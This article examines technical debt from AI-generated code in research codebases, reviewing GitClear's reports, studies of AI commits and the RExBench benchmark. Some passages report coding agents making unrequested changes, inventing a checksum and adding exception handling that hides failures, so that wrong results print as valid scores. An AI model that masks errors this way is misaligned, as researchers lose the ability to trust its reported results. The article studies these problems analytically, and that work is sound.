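# Technical debt from AI-generated code in research codebases

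## Technical debt and how research code differs from product code

Technical debt refers to shortcuts or flaws in code that save time now but make later work slower or riskier. It matters to researchers because coding agents now write much of the code behind their results, including results about AI. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits several files, runs commands and tests, and revises its own work. It can produce a working experiment in an hour, but it is harder to tell how much of the time it saves is later spent on debugging and maintenance.

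Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a script that trains a small language model on a set of documents and scores it. The agent writes the script to skip any document longer than 2,000 words by default. The results look sensible, so a colleague copies the data-loading code into the group's shared library, and other people build on it. Three months later, someone working on legal contracts finds that the limit has removed most of the data. Nobody can explain why the limit is there, because the researcher never read that line and the agent's session is gone. It may have kept the job within the memory of one graphics card, or it may have been a guess. Deleting the limit takes a minute, but a dozen experiments have already run with it, and someone has to work out which of them it affected.

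### Principal and interest

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to explain to his boss why his team kept reorganising a program for managing investment portfolios. In a later video talk, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he describes the borrowing as releasing software before the team fully understood the problem, which he thought was a good idea because the team learned from the release. Repaying the debt meant refactoring, which is changing the structure of code without changing what it does, until the program looked as if its writers had known what they were doing all along. The interest was the time the team would keep losing, until they refactored, because the code didn't match what they now knew.

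Cunningham objects to the common reading of the metaphor as permission to write code badly and tidy it up later. The debt can be repaid only if the code reflects what its writer understood at the time, however partial that was. The 2,000-word limit doesn't meet this condition because it reflects nobody's understanding. O'Brien (2026), in *Who is scientific code for?*, argues that this failure is becoming common because, with agents, research can no longer assume that at least one person understands why a piece of code exists. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls the erosion of a team's shared understanding cognitive debt. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) say it goes unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass.

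Principal is the work needed to remove a flaw. Interest is the extra work the flaw causes while it remains. Martin Fowler, a software designer, gives an example in round numbers in *Technical Debt* (2019). A new feature that should take four days takes six because the code is confusing, so the interest is two days. Cleaning up the confusion would take five days, which is the principal. For a single feature the cleanup is a waste, nine days instead of six. For three similar features it pays, just: 17 days instead of 18. In general, if the principal is P and each of n later changes costs i extra, repayment is worthwhile when

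P < n × i

The term n is hard to estimate because nobody knows in advance how often they will come back to a piece of code. Fowler also admits that P and i are guesses, and usually poor ones.

Two features of the formula matter for research. First, interest on a loan grows over time, but interest on code is due only when somebody has to work with the code, so ugly code that nobody touches can stay ugly. Second, *Quantifying Technical Debt* (2023), a review of ways to measure debt, points out that the principal, meaning the work of repairing the code, can exceed the time the shortcut saved. Leaving the document limit unexamined saved the researcher perhaps ten minutes of thought, but tracing its effects through a dozen experiments could take days. That work may well fall on someone else. Allman, in *Managing Technical Debt*, considers this the most pernicious difference from a bank loan, because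 a programmer who can leave the repair to others has little reason to keep the debt small.

Researchers infer the principal and interest of technical debt from indirect signs in the code and from projects' change records, because nobody can measure either directly from a codebase.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Commit | One recorded change to the code |
| Pull request | A proposed set of changes awaiting review |
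| Velocity | The amount of change a project makes in a period, usually in commits, lines or merged pull requests |
| Code churn | The share of new lines that someone rewrites or deletes soon after adding them, often within two weeks |
| Duplication | Blocks of code repeated in several places, so that one correction has to happen several times |
| Static analysis | Automatic checking of code for likely faults without running it |
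| Code smell | A pattern that runs correctly but tends to make code harder to understand or change |
| Cognitive complexity | A score for how hard code is to follow, based mainly on its branching and nesting |
| Silent error | A fault that lets a program finish and return a plausible but wrong result |

### Three layers of research code

Research code is code written to produce or test a finding. The extra work caused by technical debt depends on future changes to the code, so the code's expected life matters more than its tidiness. Research code falls into three layers according to how long it is expected to last.

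- **One-off scripts** run one experiment or draw one figure. They live for days or weeks and often have a single reader.
- **Shared libraries** hold the data loaders, scoring functions and plotting helpers that several people import into their own work. They live for months or years.
- **Training, data and evaluation infrastructure** prepares datasets, runs long training jobs across many machines and scores each new model. It can outlast the people who built it, and a flaw in it can reach every result the group produces.

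Published schemes make similar distinctions. *Toward Research Software Categories* (Hasselbring, Druskat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between analysis code, prototype tools and accepted infrastructure. It also describes the classes some institutions use to set quality rules, from small programs for personal use to critical software in which errors are unacceptable.

If someone runs a script twice and then deletes it, nobody has to maintain it, so cleaning up its copied blocks and unexplained numbers wastes time. Silent errors are the exception, because a wrong figure that the script put into a paper remains there after the script is deleted.

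Research scripts often stay in use longer than planned. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that was led by OpenAI staff, describes a large body of scientific software that began as prototypes for particular papers and became shared infrastructure for whole fields. Funding and careers reward publishing papers more directly than maintaining software. One of the report's cases is STAR, a program that matches RNA sequences to a reference genome. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ and is no longer actively maintained, but many other workflows rely on how it behaves.

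Agents may make this drift easier. One scientist whom O'Brien observed keeps every analysis in a single script without version control. The agent appends new alternatives with comments explaining them. The scientist does not read the comments but keeps them as context for future agents, and he rarely deletes anything. O'Brien had completed only four such observations, so this example shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

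### Where research code departs from product code

A team building a payment system knows what a correct payment looks like, but researchers often run a program because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard to tell a surprising result from an incorrect one. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem. In 2006 scientists retracted five high-profile papers because a home-made analysis program had swapped two columns of data, a mistake that went unnoticed for years. Ernst, Awon and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* to argue that the interest on technical debt in research code can include false findings as well as lost hours. This is broader than the usual definition, which Wiese (2026) quotes from the research literature in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*. That definition limits the damage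 to internal qualities, chiefly how easily people can maintain and extend the software.

Ernst and colleagues collected 28,680 comments in which the developers of nine scientific projects admitted that some piece of code was unfinished, makeshift or wrong. Most concerned ordinary coding and design problems. A smaller share concerned the science itself: unchecked assumptions, missing edge cases, and approximations that might not hold. The researchers called this scientific debt. It was most common in CESM, a climate model, where it made up about 14% of the admitted debt. In one CESM comment, a developer assumes that new ice arrives at the same temperature as the surface it lands on, and writes that someone should check whether this is consistent with energy conservation. The 2,000-word limit is a similar assumption, but no comment in the code records it.

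That difference limits how far the counts apply to agent-written code. A search for admissions finds only debt that somebody noticed and wrote down. The study also leaves out one-off scripts, since all nine projects were at least ten years old and had more than 50,000 lines of code. Its interviews with 11 contributors to long-lived projects help explain the causes of debt. All 11 described new features or results taking priority over maintenance, and eight described rework caused by debt. The interviews ended in June 2024, before AI coding tools were widespread in scientific computing, so research software had plenty of debt even without agents.

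Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. Much of the expense comes from glue code, which carries data into and out of general-purpose packages. They estimated that a mature system might be 5% machine learning code and 95% glue code, which ties the system to the quirks of the packages it uses. Data preparation also tends to grow into what they call a pipeline jungle, a tangle of joins, sampling steps and intermediate files that nobody can test without running it from end to end.

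Code from abandoned experiments also accumulates. The easiest way to try a new method is to add a switch to the main program, but ten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. The paper gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Research consists largely of trying alternatives, so this problem is probably worse in research code than in the products the engineers had in mind, and O'Brien's ever-growing script looks like an early example of it.

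Software engineers usually contain such problems by dividing a program into parts they can change independently. This works less well in machine learning because a model combines many input signals, and if the distribution of one shifts, retraining can change the weight the model gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to training settings, sampling methods and data selection. Removing the document limit therefore restores some contracts but also changes the training data for every later model, so the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones.

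The paper is an experience report with no timings and no comparison between systems with more and less debt, so it explains how debt causes problems but not how large those problems are. Its lessons apply best to training, data and evaluation infrastructure, the part of a research codebase most like the live Google systems they came from.

### Three claims inside the idea of a delayed slowdown

Sculley and colleagues also warn that a team's ability to move quickly is not evidence of low debt, because the debt's full effect appears only with time. The same worry about coding agents combines three claims: that output jumps when a group adopts them, that flaws accumulate, and that those flaws slow the work months later. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

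1. AI use adds flaws.
2. The flaws persist.
3. They slow later work enough to matter.

Showing that AI use adds flaws requires comparing the code with what the same people would have written without an agent, which would also have had flaws. The increase could come from more flaws per line, or from the same rate across many more lines. Studies that count churn, duplication and defects in AI-written repositories are relevant to whether AI use adds flaws, but a high count need not mean slower work if people soon fix or delete the code.

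Before agents, a study by Potdar and Shihab, summarised by Ernst and colleagues, found that over several releases developers removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of the debt they had admitted to. Agents could raise or lower that figure. Li and colleagues collected eight projects in which people applied agents to scientific software, several of them to clear old debt. In one, the maintainers of MHCflurry, a tool for immunology and cancer research, moved it off an ageing framework by changing nearly 10,000 lines, and its predictions stayed the same within small tolerances. If agents make repairs that easy, many flaws may not last long enough to cause harm. However, the projects come from people who had finished them and were mostly pleased, and agents did best where they could check their work against an existing output. They can't check a change to an unexplained default this way, because the old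 output is itself in doubt.

The claim that flaws slow later work enough to matter is the hardest to test, because testing it requires measuring the time people spend on later changes and ruling out other causes of delay. Ernst and colleagues hypothesize that the slowdown could reinforce itself, because AI tools produce more code and leave people understanding less of it, which makes them rely on the tools even more. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*, reviewed 104 sources on debt from AI-assisted coding, 73 of them blogs, industry reports and similar material, and still judged the long-term consequences insufficiently understood.

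Even if all three claims hold, the agent may have been worth using. Suppose it saves a group 100 hours in the spring. If its flaws add 40 hours of work over the rest of the project, the group still saves 60 hours overall, but if they add 130, the group loses 30. In Cunningham's extreme case, interest on the debt absorbs all effort and progress stops. Fowler thinks teams that skimp on quality fall behind within weeks rather than months, though he offers no data.

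Monthly output is a poor guide to whether a coding agent has saved a research group time overall. Suppose that from June, technical debt in the agent's code takes the group ten extra hours a month. The group is then slower every month than it would have been without the agent, and a chart of its monthly output would look like failure. But the time the agent saved earlier outweighs these losses until the following March, so if the project ends in December, the agent will still have saved time overall.

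## Measuring churn, duplication and defects in AI-written code

Free tools can count the flaws in an agent-written codebase in an afternoon. These counts help test two of the claims behind a delayed slowdown, that AI use adds flaws and that the flaws persist. But a count means little unless the reader knows which lines an AI wrote and how many flaws people would have put into the same code. Most published counts come without at least one of these facts, and almost all are from commercial and open-source software rather than research code.

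### How the measures work

If a researcher commits 200 lines that sample documents from a dataset, then rewrites 10 of them the following week, two-week churn is 10/200, or 5%. If an agent makes it easy to try three sampling methods, the researcher might commit all three, at 200 lines each, run them, and delete the two that did worse within the same two weeks. Churn is then 400/600, or 67%. The codebase ends up with 200 lines in both cases, but in the second case the researcher chose them after comparing three methods.

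Low churn can also mislead, because code that the researcher never looks at again has zero churn. The 2,000-word document limit described earlier stayed in place for three months, so it would not have counted as churn. Churn also depends on when people commit. If an agent revises its work ten times before the first commit, none of those revisions appear in the project's history.

For duplication, suppose the same 12-line function for loading documents appears in each of four 100-line scripts. Then 48 of the 400 lines are duplicates, or 12%, although a tool that leaves out the first copy will count 36 lines, or 9%. If the agent instead wrote the loader afresh each time, with different variable names and the steps in a different order, a tool that matches text will find no duplication. A mistake in the loader will still need correcting in four places, and those places will be harder to find.

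Some duplication in research code is deliberate. A copied script preserves the code that produced a figure, whereas a script that imports a shared loader may give a different result after someone improves the loader. Copies of a scoring function are more worrying, because correcting only one copy leaves the group with two sets of scores that it can't compare.

Researchers usually estimate defects by running static analysis and dividing the number of alerts by the number of lines or commits. If a group's code grows from 2,000 lines with 20 alerts to 6,000 lines with 60, the rate stays at 10 per 1,000 lines, but the group has three times as many alerts to deal with. Many alerts are trivial, and some serious flaws produce none. For example, no static analysis tool would flag the 2,000-word limit, because nothing is wrong with the line as code.

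### GitClear's reports

GitClear, a company that sells analytics on developers' code, has published reports on AI and code quality since 2024. The first, *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), sorted 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 by type of change. About two-thirds of the lines came from private companies and the rest from open-source projects, according to the news site DevClass.

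| Year | Churn | Copy/pasted lines | Moved lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 24.8% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.9% |

A line counts as moved when someone cuts it and pastes it unchanged into another file or function. People mostly do this when refactoring, so Harding and Kloster read the fall in moved lines as a fall in refactoring and reuse. Copy/pasted lines are identical lines that a single commit puts into several files or functions. Counting them probably understates duplication, because the count would miss a loader repeated in four scripts committed on four different days.

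Harding and Kloster could not distinguish AI-written lines from human ones, so they assumed that the prevalence of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. They found a correlation of 0.98 between these figures and churn, but this is weak evidence of a link because almost any two series of three rising numbers correlate strongly. The timing of the decline in moved code also fits poorly with Copilot as the cause. The largest fall, 4.3 percentage points, came in 2022, when they assumed Copilot's prevalence was at most 10%.

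The share of moved code can also fall without anyone refactoring less. If the amount of moved code had stayed constant while all other changes grew by 64%, its share would have dropped from 25% to 16.9%, as in the table. Writing more new code while doing the same amount of refactoring might still be a problem, but a milder one than Harding and Kloster describe.

Other writers have misreported the churn figures. Kunal (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is a Time Bomb*, writes that a study of 153 million lines found that churn of AI-generated code jumped from 33% to 40%. The study of that size is Harding and Kloster's, and their figures are 3.3% and 5.5% for all code, not just AI-generated code. Readers can catch the mistake only because the post mentions the number of lines, which is enough to find the original study.

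The claim that AI-written code raises maintenance costs by 300% circulates without a study behind it, so nobody can check whose costs rose, over what period, or compared with what. It could be a garbled version of a sound claim, but the original can't be recovered, so the figure should not go into any estimate. Expectations are also a poor substitute for measurement. *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Appian in which 96% of respondents expected AI-built applications to increase their organisation's technical debt. Despite the article's title, this result does not show that technical debt has already increased.

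GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the company's data to 211 million changed lines, ending in December 2024. It found a fourfold rise in cloned code, and for the first time copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved ones. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025, while copy/pasted code rose from 8% to 18%. The 2025 values look like projections, since the data stop a year earlier. GitClear's projections need some caution, because the often-repeated 7% churn for 2024 comes from a curve that Harding and Kloster had a GPT-4 model fit to earlier years for the 2024 report.

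The 2025 report has the same weakness as the first. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, acknowledges that all of GitClear's earlier research analysed long-term correlations with the rise of AI. For the new report, published in January 2026, the company obtained usage records from the coding tools Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code and compared 2,172 developer-weeks (each one person's work in one week) from late 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week and non-users nine. Harding puts the ratio at 9.4, against 4.2 for output, so regular users churned about 2.2 times as much per unit of output. They had 4.1 times as many copy/pasted lines, roughly in proportion to their output.

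The records identify heavy users of AI rather than AI-written lines, and heavy users differ from other developers in several ways. Harding suspects that more of them are senior engineers or work at start-ups, and that people turn to AI in weeks when they are already busy prototyping. When Harding compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, the difference in output was a 25% rise rather than a 4.2-fold gap. The 9.4-fold gap in churn also comes from comparing different people, so it too could be much smaller in a year-on-year comparison. Harding also lists several causes of churn besides bad code, and thinks some churn is senior developers polishing rough AI drafts before review.

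GitClear's latest report covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results:

- Duplicated blocks of five or more lines rose 81%.
- Moved code fell 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell 74%.
- Code that hides errors rose 47%.

GitClear now classes about a quarter of commits as AI-assisted, but these trends cover all commits. That quarter alone is not enough to explain the fall in moved code. Even if AI-assisted commits moved no code and other commits moved as much as before, the AI-assisted ones would have to contain 70% of all changed lines to lower the overall share by 70%. They may well be larger than average, and plenty of developers use AI without leaving a record, but some of the change could have nothing to do with AI. The trends may also be flattening, since Harding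 told LeadDev that duplication had grown less than before and churn had grown "only somewhat".

The figure on hidden errors matters most for research code. GitClear counts constructs that keep a program running when it meets unexpected input, such as blocks that catch an error and carry on, operators that skip missing values, and stand-in functions that do nothing. Many of these are sensible in a product such as a shop's website, which should stay up when one photograph is missing. But an experiment that skips every file it can't read and still prints a score should have stopped, because the score may be wrong without anyone noticing.

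GitClear has a commercial interest in reporting alarming trends because it sells tools that measure them. Harding and Kloster recommend developer analytics tools, including GitClear's, for detecting bad code. Readers of the 2025 report must give contact details that the company uses for marketing, and the January 2026 report ends with an offer of discounts. This interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and the January 2026 report is fairly favourable to AI, but independent studies with better attribution deserve more weight.

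### Checking each AI commit before and after

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, dealt with attribution by studying only commits marked as the work of an AI tool. Coding agents often leave such a mark in a project's history, such as a bot account or a line naming the AI as co-author. The researchers found 302,579 of these commits in 6,299 GitHub repositories, from five assistants: Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. When they checked a sample by hand, all 99 commits they could verify were correctly attributed.

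For each commit, they ran static analysis on the changed files immediately before and after it. They counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only after the commit and on a line the commit changed. They then searched for the same issue in the latest version of the repository to see whether it had survived. The analysis covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and excluded tests, documentation and configuration files.

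The researchers found 484,366 introduced issues. Code smells made up 89.3%, correctness faults 6.0% and security problems 4.7%. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was catching errors too broadly, which fits GitClear's finding about hidden errors. In one commit to ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude wrote code that ignores any failure to load a file's metadata.

About 91% of the commits introduced no issues that the tools could detect. The remaining 27,677 commits, or 9.1%, introduced an average of 17.5 each, for a total of about half a million. Correctness faults came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180, and more than four-fifths of these faults were names that the code used without defining. A single missing import can trigger an alert at every line that needs it, so a small number of bad commits probably account for much of the total. The hand check suggests that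 about 14% of all the issues were false alarms.

An undefined name is usually easy to find, because the program crashes when it reaches the line. In librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it, and a maintainer fixed the fault three weeks later. An equally simple fault in firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, lasted 42 days.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. They added more correctness faults than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. The small net reduction in smells could easily come from the counting rules. An issue counted as added only if it was on a changed line, but any issue that disappeared from a file counted as fixed, even if the agent had just deleted the code containing it. The same rules favour fixes in the security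 count, so the increase there is harder to dismiss.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The rate varied little with age.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

The oldest issues don't have the lowest survival rate, as we would expect if developers were steadily working through the backlog. Perhaps developers clear most issues within weeks and leave the rest. But the rows come from different commits, made with different versions of the tools, so the table isn't enough to confirm this. Researchers could find out by following the same issues from month to month.

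An issue can also disappear without anyone repairing it. Liu and colleagues counted a file's issues as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. Flaws in one-off research scripts normally disappear this way. The 77% of issues that disappeared is more than the share of admitted debt that developers removed in Potdar and Shihab's study, which predates coding agents. But the two figures are hardly comparable, because an unused variable is much easier to remove than a design problem that a developer admitted in a comment.

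Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison group because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which would make a human baseline unreliable. Without one, the study can't show whether people doing the same work would have introduced issues in 5% of commits or in 20%. It therefore offers good evidence that some flaws in AI commits persist, but almost none about whether using AI added flaws.

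The paper's rates also changed between versions. In an earlier version, more than 15% of every assistant's commits had issues. In the latest version, the share ranges from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. The survival rate fell from 24.2% to 22.7%. The number of issues hardly changed, from 484,606 to 484,366, so the researchers probably revised which commits they counted. The ranking of assistants means little in either version because people use the assistants for different work.

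For research code, the results apply best to shared libraries. All the repositories had at least 100 GitHub stars (public bookmarks), and few one-off experiment scripts would attract that much interest from outside the project.

### Comparing AI code with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a human comparison group in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for code with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece with one or two human-written pieces from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, of similar length and from nearby folders. To keep unlabelled AI code out of the human group, they took the human pieces from before the repository's first known AI commit. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units, and for 7,471 whole files.

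The two kinds of code were nearly the same on measures of size, complexity and structure. Where they differed, the AI code mostly looked better.

| Measure | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 14.29% | 27.57% |
| Static analysis alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |

AI code had a higher alert rate than human code in C. In Python, which much research code uses, it had a lower alert rate and fewer high-risk alerts.

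The duplication result seems to contradict GitClear's because the two studies measure different things. GitClear tracks how much duplication developers add each year across all their work. Mao and colleagues measured how much of each piece of code also appeared elsewhere, and nearly all of the gap came from copies in other files. Human code from neighbouring folders may contain a lot of shared boilerplate, although the gap remained when the researchers used only one human match for each AI piece.

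AI tools may also produce duplicate code that text matching misses. Harding told LeadDev that teams end up with five implementations of the same thing that are "similar yet different". Mao and colleagues' tool detects copied text, so it would miss many of these. To find them in a research codebase, someone has to search by purpose, for instance by listing every function that loads the dataset or computes accuracy.

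The results for follow-up work were less favourable to AI. In the first week, the AI commits needed about as much further work as the human ones. Over 30 and 90 days, more people worked on the AI-written code, and they returned to it more often and changed more lines. The AI-written code was also slightly more likely to receive a fix. Most commits needed little follow-up, so a minority of them accounted for the extra work.

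This is the closest these studies come to showing that AI-written code creates extra work later, but it has a serious weakness. Mao and colleagues took the human code from stable periods, in which the size of the repository varied by no more than 20%. They took the AI code from whenever developers used AI, which may often have been while they were building something new. Code in a growing part of a project gets changed more, whoever wrote it. More follow-up changes may also mean that the code was useful enough to build on.

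The sample is also a poor guide to coding agents. A developer who pastes in a function from ChatGPT and credits it in a comment has chosen that function and decided where it should go, while an agent that edits a dozen files leaves the developer fewer such decisions. The low alert rates therefore come from AI code that people handled with some care, and they might not hold for a researcher who accepts whatever the agent produces.

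*State of Software 2026* (2026), from the code quality assessment company Software Improvement Group, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about enterprise software. It reports that AI-generated code is less maintainable than human code, especially in large systems, and has twice as many security violations. The company estimates that only 1.9% of enterprise code in production is AI-generated, so it is comparing a small, recent body of code with everything that came before. The two differ in age, purpose and authorship, and Mao and colleagues' matching handles these differences better.

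Another approach is to compare projects with their own past. In an interrupted time series, researchers fit the trend in a measure before some event and test whether its level or slope changes afterwards. Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, did this for 1,091 open-source Python repositories, with the spread of generative AI as the event. Code debt began to build up faster in small and medium projects but stayed stable in large ones. In the large projects, architectural debt, which broadly means flaws in how parts of a program depend on one another, fell faster than before, while design debt rose.

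Most research codebases are small or medium, and many are in Python, so this result applies to them better than most. But the study compares time periods and doesn't separate AI-written code from the rest, so anything else that changed in open-source Python at about the same time could have affected the trend. The mixed result for large projects is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI makes everything worse. A study of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, by He and colleagues, did find a lasting rise in code complexity.

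A cleaner test would give an agent and a person the same task in the same codebase. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do roughly this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, meaning that they published the design before collecting results. They will take problems that developers fixed before 2021, when the fixes were almost certainly human work, and restore each project to its state just before the fix. An agent will then get the problem description and the code, but not the project's history. They will use static analysis to measure how much debt the human and agent fixes each add, and will also compare how debt builds up across releases.

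The design removes most, but not all, of the differences that complicate the other studies. The projects are well-known open-source ones, so the models have probably seen many of the human fixes in their training data, which could make the agents look better than they are on new work. The agents could also look worse than they would in normal use, because they will work alone, without a developer to review their patches and ask for changes. Newer models have already overtaken the three that the researchers chose in March 2026 (GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5), and the study has no results yet.

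A research group can do better with its own code, because it can ask its members who used an agent for what. It can run Liu and colleagues' before-and-after check on agent commits and human commits from the same months and parts of the codebase. A few dozen of each won't give precise rates, but they would be enough to show whether the alerts in the agent's code are mostly unused variables or swallowed errors, and whether other people import the affected files.

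### Faults that the counts miss

All of these measures depend on patterns that a program can recognise. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, looked instead at problems that developers had noticed and blamed on AI. They searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and confirmed 230 by hand. They added 453 exchanges in which ChatGPT made a visible mistake, and interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools. They used these to list 87 types of problem, 50 of which were missing from earlier lists.

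Functional errors, where the code does the wrong thing, made up 38.8% of the cases. About a quarter involved code that would not build or contained basic errors. These are shares of the problems that people noticed and wrote about, so they don't measure how often AI code fails. Silent faults and minor untidiness must be under-represented, because few developers would write a commit message about an unused variable that Copilot left behind.

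The examples show what static analysis misses. In one project, Copilot updated a security library to the right version but made up the checksum, the long code that a script uses to confirm that it has downloaded the right file. A made-up checksum looks like a real one. In another project, Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically, "for no reason", as the developer put it. In a third case, ChatGPT was extending a program and dropped several functions that it had written correctly earlier in the conversation. The new code could have passed every automatic check, since the fault was the absence of those functions.

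The findings also depended on the data source. Unsuitable or incorrect algorithms appeared in 54 of the ChatGPT exchanges but only seven of the commits. Tufano and colleagues think this is because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. If so, project histories understate how often AI gets the approach wrong, and measures of churn and defects leave out the time people spend catching these errors.

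That filter works only when the error is visible. The developer of the poll could see that the options were in the wrong order. If the same needless sorting had reordered a dataset's labels but not its examples, every label could have ended up on the wrong example. The code would still have run without adding duplication or churn, and quite possibly without triggering an alert.

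## Finding errors that leave research code running but wrong

Training a model on mislabelled examples still produces a model and a score. Errors like this are probably the most harmful technical debt in research code, because nothing forces anyone to look for them. A crash might take an afternoon to fix, but a wrong number affects every experiment that relies on it before somebody notices, and some of those results may already be published.

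Researchers are also poorly placed to notice these errors, because the oracle problem means that a wrong result can pass for a discovery, and few researchers have much testing or review. *scicode-lint* (2026), which presents a tool for finding methodological mistakes in Python code, reports that over half of researchers develop their own software and that the scientists who write most research code rarely have access to expert review. Later work then builds on the wrong result, using the score as a baseline for new models and the script as a template for new experiments.

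### How skipped files change a score

Suppose a group tests a document classifier on 800 web pages and 200 old contracts. The contracts use a text encoding that the group's loader can't read. An agent has written the evaluation loop:

```python
correct = total = 0
for path in paths:
    try:
        text = load(path)
        correct += (classify(text) == labels[path])
        total += 1
    except Exception:
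        continue
print(correct / total)
```

The `except Exception` line is a broad exception handler, the commonest code smell in Liu and colleagues' AI commits. It catches every ordinary error instead of one the programmer expected, with the following effect:

1. The loader fails on each of the 200 contracts.
2. The handler discards the error and the loop moves to the next file, so `total` ends at 800 instead of 1,000.
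3. Classifier A labels 720 of the 800 web pages correctly, and the script prints 90%.
4. If the loader had read the contracts, A would have got 100 of them right, for a true score of 820/1,000, or 82%.

The group then compares A with a second classifier, B.

| Classifier | Web pages correct | Contracts correct | Printed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 90% | 82% |
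| B | 704 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 88% | 86.4% |

The group keeps A, although B is better. Months later someone repairs the loader and A's score drops by eight points, which looks as if the repair broke something. Once the group works out what happened, it has to repeat every comparison it made with the old loop.

The handler also catches errors from the call to `classify`. If a classifier runs out of memory on long documents, the loop leaves those documents out of the classifier's score, which can inflate the score if they are the hardest to classify.

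### Agents extending published experiments

In *RExBench*, Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents write AI research code that runs but gives wrong results. They gave agents 12 published papers with their code and asked for an extension of each, such as repeating an experiment with a different model. An expert had already written a correct version of each extension. Where results varied from run to run, the researchers ran the expert's code five times and accepted an agent's results only if these fell within two standard deviations of the average.

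The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands framework, wrote code that ran without errors in 68% of attempts but gave the right result in only 33%. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 70% and 42%.

Edwards and colleagues warn that silent errors increase as models improve, having counted six for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of that rise comes from code that no longer crashes, since a program has to finish before it can be silently wrong. By the published rates, between about 40% and 50% of finished runs were wrong for each of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, so a finished run was no more trustworthy with the newer models.

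Two of the errors closely resemble the skipped contracts. In one task, both Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 misused a class from a language-processing library, which raised an exception. Their code caught the exception and fell back on the sentence structure from the original paper, so the script ran without testing the new idea. In another task, GPT-5 misread the output of a library that measures code complexity, and its program substituted a default of 0.0. The final numbers were identical to those of the original experiment, so a researcher could easily have reported that the extension made no difference.

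Of 24 silent errors that the researchers graded, 16 needed only a small local fix. Many of the errors that were harder to fix came from unrequested changes, including extra exception handling. Finding the cause of an error was more difficult than fixing it, and even the experts who had written the correct solutions couldn't always do it.

These rates may not hold for a research group today. Edwards and colleagues didn't let the agents run Python, so the agents couldn't test their work the way coding agents normally do. Newer models would probably also do better. But the instructions were much clearer than a supervisor's passing suggestion, and a group running a new experiment has no finished expert solution to check it against.

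### Leakage and misleading evaluations

Code can also do what its writer intended and still measure the wrong thing. The best-documented case is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test documents also appear in the training set. If a model has memorised those 200 and gets 75% of the others right, it scores 80% instead of 75%. Because the mistake makes the result look better, nobody has a reason to investigate.

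People often made this mistake before they had coding agents. Both *scicode-lint* and *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cite counts by Kapoor and Narayanan, who had found leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields by 2023 and 648 papers in 30 fields by 2025. The rise partly reflects more searching, so it doesn't show that leakage became more common.

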